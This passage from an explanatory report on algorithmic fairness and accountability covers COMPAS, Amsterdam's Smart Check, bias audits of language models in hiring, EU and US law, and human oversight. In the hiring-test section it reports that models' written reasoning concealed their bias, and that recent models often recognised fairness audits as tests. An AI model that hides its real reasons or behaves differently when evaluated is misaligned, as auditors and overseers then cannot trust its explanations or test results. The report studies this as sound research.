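Both analyses were right about the data. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants and found that 51% of those who were Black and 39% of those who were white reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants (51/49 divided by 39/61). The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The base rates therefore made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but not this particular one. Northpointe could, for example, have equalised the false positive rates by missing a larger share of Black reoffenders.

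Which imbalance matters most depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for defendants who would not have reoffended is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by the fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rating adds ten months in prison and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, the average difference is two months. ProPublica's metric therefore deserves a lot of weight in sentencing. It deserves much less if a high score only brings an offer of help. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so the miss rate is usually more important.

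The base rates are also open to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in this setting as future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating the danger from Black defendants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

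Amsterdam had to choose between these metrics for Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications. Unusually, the city let outsiders examine the system. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and sent its own tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because the newsroom could not see individual records and the city did not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

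Before Smart Check, a caseworker in Amsterdam read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher proportion of justified ones and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

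The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model whose predictions are fairly easy to follow. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to investigators. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the case merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

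The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city conceded that the labels were partly subjective.

The original model looked better or worse for people without Dutch nationality depending on the metric.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
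| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false discovery rate (100% minus precision) was the only one of these metrics that was worse for Dutch applicants. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases were labelled worth investigating, so the city could not have equalised all of the metrics.

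It decided to equalise the false positive share to spread unjustified investigations evenly across groups. This choice is defensible, but it is a lenient test of the model when one group's base rate is higher. If both groups had a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still face a 34% chance of one, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen metric, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

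The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and suspicion. The two groups then had almost equal false positive shares, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

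A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates had meanwhile asked the city to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables in response to the council's earlier feedback, but went ahead.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

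The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which half the cases were suspicious, which made its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men, that probability would fall to about 4%. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped to settle whether the gap was due to chance.

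The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned that reweighting for one characteristic could leave the model unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. The auditor Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Amsterdam has ended the pilot and returned to those caseworkers. This didn't make the screening fair, but it was reasonable because the model had shown no gain in effectiveness that could justify its risks.

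### Tests of language models in hiring

Researchers usually test language models for bias with a method from labour economics. They submit the same CV under different names and compare the decisions. When economists did this with American employers in the early 2000s, applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. For each model, they used real job adverts and created 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or white name. They then asked the model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured applicants with Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant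 gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

The impact ratio depends on the share of applicants invited as well as the gap in percentage points. If a model invites 50% of the favoured group, a gap of 2 points gives a ratio of 0.96. If it invites only 6%, the same gap gives 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer with many applicants for each job should therefore take even small gaps in a test seriously.

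The prompt can also change the result of a bias test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias in simple tests of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. When the prompts included details like a company's name and culture, or instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. This happened even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks then located the directions in the models' internal activations that corresponded to race and gender, and shifted the activations along them to the midpoint between groups. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case.

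The most recent models may be less biased, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect.

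When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so the tie is weak evidence of how they behave in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, because the models rarely identified these as tests. For hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 positions for Black names, but for lending and triage they could rule out only larger penalties.

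A company using AI to hire could pass a test of its interview decisions and still discriminate in its salary offers. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, in every combination of model and assigned role. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favoured hiring women yet recommended lower pay for them.

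Changing a name mainly tests for direct discrimination. A model that penalises career gaps would treat Emily and Ryan identically if both had the same gap, so the test would not reveal that more women than men have one. Finding indirect discrimination requires data on real applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed data from the company pymetrics, whose algorithms (not language models) assessed applicants on how they played online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. American guidelines assess each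 job separately, so the overall ratio was the wrong one to check. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, which limits the precision of these figures.

When several employers use the same software, it can reject the same applicant everywhere, and no group metric measures that harm. In the same data, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten, a higher share than independent decisions would produce.

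### Can software determine whether a decision is discriminatory?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that fairness under EU law can't be automated, because the law prohibits a "particular disadvantage" without stating how large it must be. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is, which evidence counts and whether the employer's justification is good enough. They sometimes rely on common sense instead of statistics.

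The result of a discrimination test can depend on which people are compared. For software that ranks call-centre applicants, a judge could consider everyone who applied, only those with the required experience, or everyone in the area who might have applied if they had seen the advert. A program can calculate an impact ratio for each group, but it can't determine which group is legally relevant. "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" argues that this flexibility is deliberate, and that a toolkit labelling a system fair at a ratio of 0.8 would replace a judge's reasoning with a threshold that EU law does not contain.

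Providers can't ask a judge before every software update, so they need some way to notice problems early, and regulators need figures they can compare. Wachter and colleagues accept much of this and propose a standard statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, as evidence for courts. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

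In the example with groups A and B, B makes up 62% of rejected applicants but only 29% of selected ones. Among qualified applicants, B makes up 29% of both the rejected and the selected, so the disparity disappears. This would show a judge that the case depends on whether "qualified" was a fair standard. But the statistic's usefulness depends on which factor someone chooses to hold constant. If an employer compared only people with ten years of unbroken employment, the figures could hide a real disadvantage to mothers.

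Software can therefore flag possible discrimination, but it shouldn't decide whether discrimination has occurred. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, adds that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That is a reason to keep measuring after a system goes into use, as Amsterdam did.

### What EU law requires

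EU equality law already applies to employers who use AI. Article 10 of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, will also require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They will have to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data will also have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

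Article 10 contains no fairness metric and no maximum gap between groups. It also concerns the data much more than the decisions. A provider could have excellent data on groups A and B, build the system in the example and still have to work out for itself whether an impact ratio of 0.4 is acceptable. (Calculating the ratio at all requires the kind of sensitive data that Article 4a lets providers process.)

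A draft European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to supply more detail. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias caused by the algorithm's design. This improves on examining the data alone, because a threshold like Smart Check's 0.56 can create a disparity that does not appear in the training set.

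The draft's scope also includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording gives engineers a specification to test against, but indirect discrimination doesn't depend on what the provider wanted, and a provider that never thought about parents would have no specification to violate. *Standardised bias?* questions more generally whether technical standards can settle such matters and whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to try. Standards bodies could avoid the hardest part of this problem by requiring providers to report several metrics for each group, with error margins, and leaving the question of which gaps are acceptable to the law.

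### The American retreat from disparate impact

The United States developed the four-fifths rule, but its federal government now opposes the legal theory behind it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. Several agencies have followed:

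- On 15 September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its staff to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025).
- On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that these provisions were more than 50 years old.
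- On 10 June 2026 the Department of Transportation made a similar change to its own rules.

The Justice Department has gone further in a legal opinion described in HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). The department argues that liability based on unequal results alone is unconstitutional, and that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unlawful. In its view, unequal results can at most be evidence of intentional discrimination. Otherwise, it argues, employers who fear a lawsuit will start considering race to improve their figures.

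Disparate-impact law does put pressure on employers to treat groups differently. The employer in the example could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 only by selecting many unqualified people from B or rejecting more people from A, and the easiest way to do either is to apply different standards to the two groups. But the law doesn't require this, because an employer can keep a rule that is job-related and necessary. Requiring proof of intent also works poorly for software. Without disparate-impact law, a mother whom a model rejected for a career gap would have to prove that someone meant to exclude her, even though the model has no intentions and its developers may not know that it rejects people for career gaps.

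The retreat is limited because agencies can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact in employment, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, expressly covers. New York City still requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The executive order asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, so state rules may also be challenged.

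Colorado had gone furthest among the states with its 2024 AI Act, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty was due to apply from 30 June 2026 but never took effect, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

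EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that companies no longer have to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments or report to the attorney general. They must still tell people when they use automated technology in such decisions, and people who receive an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal information. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects some companies to keep the safeguards anyway, partly because they can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to correct a file that leaves out one of her jobs, but the new law won't require the employer to check whether its software rejects women more often than men.

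## Responsibility

"Responsible AI" can refer to a duty to act, a duty to answer for what happened, blame, or liability to pay. Software can't bear any of these, so this requirement concerns the people and organisations behind a system. In the earlier example, a recruiter rejected an applicant after software lost the record of one of her previous jobs and ranked her 74th.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | In this case | Useful evidence |
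|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | Who had to prevent the problem? | The provider, by testing how the software reads CVs; the employer, by supervising its use | Contracts, job descriptions, test plans |
| Accountability | Who has to explain the result and respond to her? | Mainly the employer | Complaint records, logs |
| Blame | Who acted wrongly and could have known better? | Perhaps an engineer who noticed the fault and kept quiet | Warnings, emails |
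| Liability | Who has to pay? | Depends on the law and on what she can prove | Proof of the damage and its cause |

The duty to act, the duty to answer for what happens and the duty to compensate often fall on different people. A manufacturer may have to compensate an injured customer although nobody at the company did anything wrong. A new chief executive has to answer for a predecessor's decisions. The OECD's accountability principle covers the duty to act and the duty to answer, and the Ethics Guidelines add redress, but neither document specifies who pays.

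### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee its behaviour and to act differently.
2. A learning machine changes through experience, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
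3. They therefore lack control over its behaviour, and nobody can fairly hold them morally responsible or liable for it.
4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
5. Society therefore faces harms for which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

The claim about prediction is the weakest. A provider can't predict which applicants its software will misjudge, but it can measure how many. If tests show that the software misses 20% of suitable applicants, a provider that sells it anyway knows that about 200 of the next 1,000 suitable applicants will lose a chance at a job. Dog owners can't predict a particular bite either, but they are still responsible for letting an aggressive dog off the lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument in a form that is easier to defend: the less people can control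 a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and liability alike, although the law often separates them. Employers pay for many employee mistakes they did not foresee. Legislators can likewise decide in advance who must supervise an AI system and who must pay for the harm it causes. Anyone who then lets a machine act on their behalf accepts these obligations before it acts.

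This reply works well for duties and liability but doesn't fully answer the argument about blame. If a provider tests its software thoroughly and it still fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, nobody deserves blame. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody deserves blame when a healthy-looking tree falls on a car either, and the car's owner mostly needs someone to pay for the repair.

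Many apparent responsibility gaps have nothing to do with machine learning. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators. Horizon did not learn from data, and people could have found and admitted its faults. But the supplier, Fujitsu, shared responsibility with the Post Office's managers, investigators and lawyers, which made it hard to say who was responsible. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Organisations can greatly reduce this problem by naming the person who must act on a warning and giving that person enough authority to do so.

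### The moral crumple zone

The Post Office branch managers had the opposite problem. They took the blame for software they couldn't inspect or correct. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

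One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and they made fatal mistakes. Many accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes and much less on the automation that had left the pilots out of practice.

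A person who is blamed for an automated system's failure may still have done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

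An assessor can look for a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, before anything goes wrong. The assessor checks whether that person has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. A recruiter with half an hour to review 200 ranked applications has nine seconds for each. If the employer's policy makes that recruiter responsible for every mistake, the recruiter can be blamed for mistakes they had too little time to catch.

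### Providers, deployers and suppliers

The AI Act avoids much of the many-hands problem by giving most duties to one company, the provider. Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the system meets the requirements, run a quality-management system, carry out the conformity assessment and correct faults. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and stop using the system.

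Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

In the last case, a small employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may unexpectedly become the provider of a hiring system. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment and write technical documentation, and it probably has neither the expertise nor the information to do so.

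The Digital Omnibus on AI tried to improve the information passed between providers. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the original provider must cooperate with the new one. Where relevant, this cooperation now expressly includes supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Companies that breach these duties now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

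But the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of the chatbot could therefore avoid this duty to the employer by adding a sentence to its terms of use. That is fair to a provider whose customer ignores a clear warning, but it becomes a loophole if the provider writes the warning and then markets the chatbot to recruiters.

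Suppliers of models, tools and components must also agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. All of these rules, like the other high-risk duties, apply to the uses listed in Annex III only from December 2027.

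### Responsibility inside a company

Making a company responsible doesn't determine who inside it must act. Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses this for providers of models with systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, lists four responsibilities that signatories must allocate. The examples below are illustrative.

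- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A committee of the board could do this.
- **Risk ownership:** managing a particular risk. The head of a research team could own the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work. This could be the job of a chief risk officer.
- **Risk assurance:** giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements work. Internal or external auditors could provide it.

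Banks have long separated these jobs because the person who owns a risk often also wants the product to go on sale. A research head whose bonus depends on a release date should not decide alone whether the model is safe enough.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An assessor can check the allocation of responsibility from an organisation chart and count staff and computing time. Culture is much harder to measure, but one useful indicator would be how often the monitoring team asked for a delay in the past year and what happened next. An assessor could also run a drill at three in the morning to see whether the risk owner can stop a training run.

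### Due diligence along the supply chain

The AI Act says little about investors, companies that label data and many other businesses involved in AI. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which covers all of them and has the backing of its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU. The guidance is voluntary. It has six steps, which an employer could apply to applicant-ranking software like this:

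1. Write a policy on AI and make a senior manager responsible for it.
2. Identify how the software could harm people, starting with the most serious risks.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm, for instance by pressing the provider to fix how the software reads CVs.
4. Track whether this worked.
5. Tell applicants and the public what the company found and did.
6. Help to put things right, for instance by reconsidering the people it wrongly rejected.

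(The terms can confuse readers of both documents. In the OECD's vocabulary, deploying a system means making it available, so the AI Act's deployer is closer to what the guidance calls a user.)

A company's responsibility depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is only directly linked to it through a business partner. A company that causes harm should stop it and repair the damage. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, repair its share of the damage and use its influence on others. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should press its partner to act, but need not provide the remedy itself.

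The OECD illustrates contribution to harm with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. A customer that was reportedly fined for unlawful union-busting uses the software to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller contributes to the harm because the software's intended use made the harm likely, the product lacked sufficient safeguards and the customer had a bad record. If the seller instead provides the software to a university for a study, and the university secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed in this sense.

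In another example, a company buys labelled images to train a system that detects skin cancer. The supplier's workers suffer psychological harm from looking at graphic pictures and get no support. The buyer is directly linked to this harm. If the buyer keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may become a contributor.

These distinctions are more useful than a general call for accountability, because they give a company some responsibility for foreseeable misuse without making it answer for everything a customer does. But a contribution must be "substantial", a term with no set threshold. Enforcement is also weak. Anyone can bring a complaint to a National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the OECD's standards for companies. The office can mediate and make recommendations, but it can't order compensation.

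OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that took part in the negotiations, was disappointed by the final text. It says the guidance lacks detailed examples of the wide range of harms from AI and neglects governments as users and possible misusers of AI. It also thinks the OECD should have stated that other AI laws and standards do too little about remedies and consulting the people affected. But it values the six steps and recommends the guidance to campaigners. The criticism about examples is fair, since a company that has never thought about data labellers may not look for harm to them. The OECD plans to publish use cases online, which could fill some of this gap.

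### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

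The word "separately" matters because two checkers catch more false matches when they work independently. If each independently misses half, only a quarter will get past both. If the second checker can see that the first has approved the match and usually agrees, close to half will get past both.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus did not change this duty, but it weakened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which no longer requires any particular level of knowledge. When providers and deployers choose their literacy measures, they must still consider their staff's experience and the people on whom the system will be used, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a short online course that half the staff fail,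 but from December 2027 it could not lawfully assign an untrained recruiter to oversee a high-risk ranking system.

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in September 2026. According to the German standards institute DIN, it contains requirements and guidance for all sectors, primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. This focus on providers fits Article 14, but a provider can design an excellent override button and still have no say in how many cases the deployer gives each reviewer per hour.

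### Do people catch the errors?

People using an AI system often miss errors they could have caught without it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

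The study had no condition without suggestions, so some of the 12 images might have been difficult anyway, but it is hard to explain such a large difference that way. The problem could be even worse in practice, because users have much less reason to suspect a system that is wrong in 1 of 100 cases than one that is wrong in 30.

People making hiring decisions show the same tendency. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each evaluate 44 CVs with help from AI. Those with a better AI system put in less effort and made less accurate judgements than those with a worse one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants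 followed the bias up to about 90% of the time. They were not deciding about real jobs, which may have made them less careful.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but better than people without AI.

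A test of oversight should count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers catch 45% of the errors, or 225, but also overturn 2% of the correct decisions, or 190. The total falls from 500 errors to 465. At three minutes per decision, the employer pays for 500 hours of review to remove 35 errors. If the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the total rises from 500 to 590.

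Better procedures can reduce overreliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for instance by making their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. An employer that measures only staff satisfaction or speed would probably remove those designs.

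In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt bad systems and blame the overseers. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. This is a sensible reading of "effectively" in Article 14, though the article does not expressly require such a test. Human review is worth keeping even where it adds little accuracy, because a refused applicant may need someone who can listen to her and change the decision.

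### Who pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems and software that customers use online, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

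Suppose software for sorting emergency calls marks a man's cardiac arrest as routine, and he suffers brain damage. He must prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.
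- If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he may only need to show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes over liability for it, much as it takes over the provider's duties under Article 25.

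The hardest question is what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the software misses one cardiac arrest in 10,000 and dispatchers alone would miss ten, the manufacturer will argue that a single miss doesn't make it defective. The man's case could be helped if the manufacturer broke the AI Act's safety rules, but those rules don't yet apply to high-risk systems, and many older systems will stay exempt. Manufacturers may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. National law can remove that defence, but where it remains, something like Matthias's gap could survive.

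The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. The applicant whose CV was rejected therefore can't use the directive to claim lost wages.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discrimination still have some help, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. Someone who loses money because of a careless credit score must rely more on national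 law, which differs between countries.

### Air Canada and Workday

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, was an easy case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website correctly stated that they could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused a refund.

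Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that an unpredictable output does little to reduce a company's responsibility when the same company runs the system and uses it to speak to customers.

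*Mobley v. Workday* is harder because the company that made the screening software was not the one hiring. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal court in California let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

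One of the court's aims was to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Otherwise an employer could blame the software for a rejection, and the software company could reply that it hadn't hired or rejected anyone. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agency theory at the time, before the federal government turned against disparate-impact claims.

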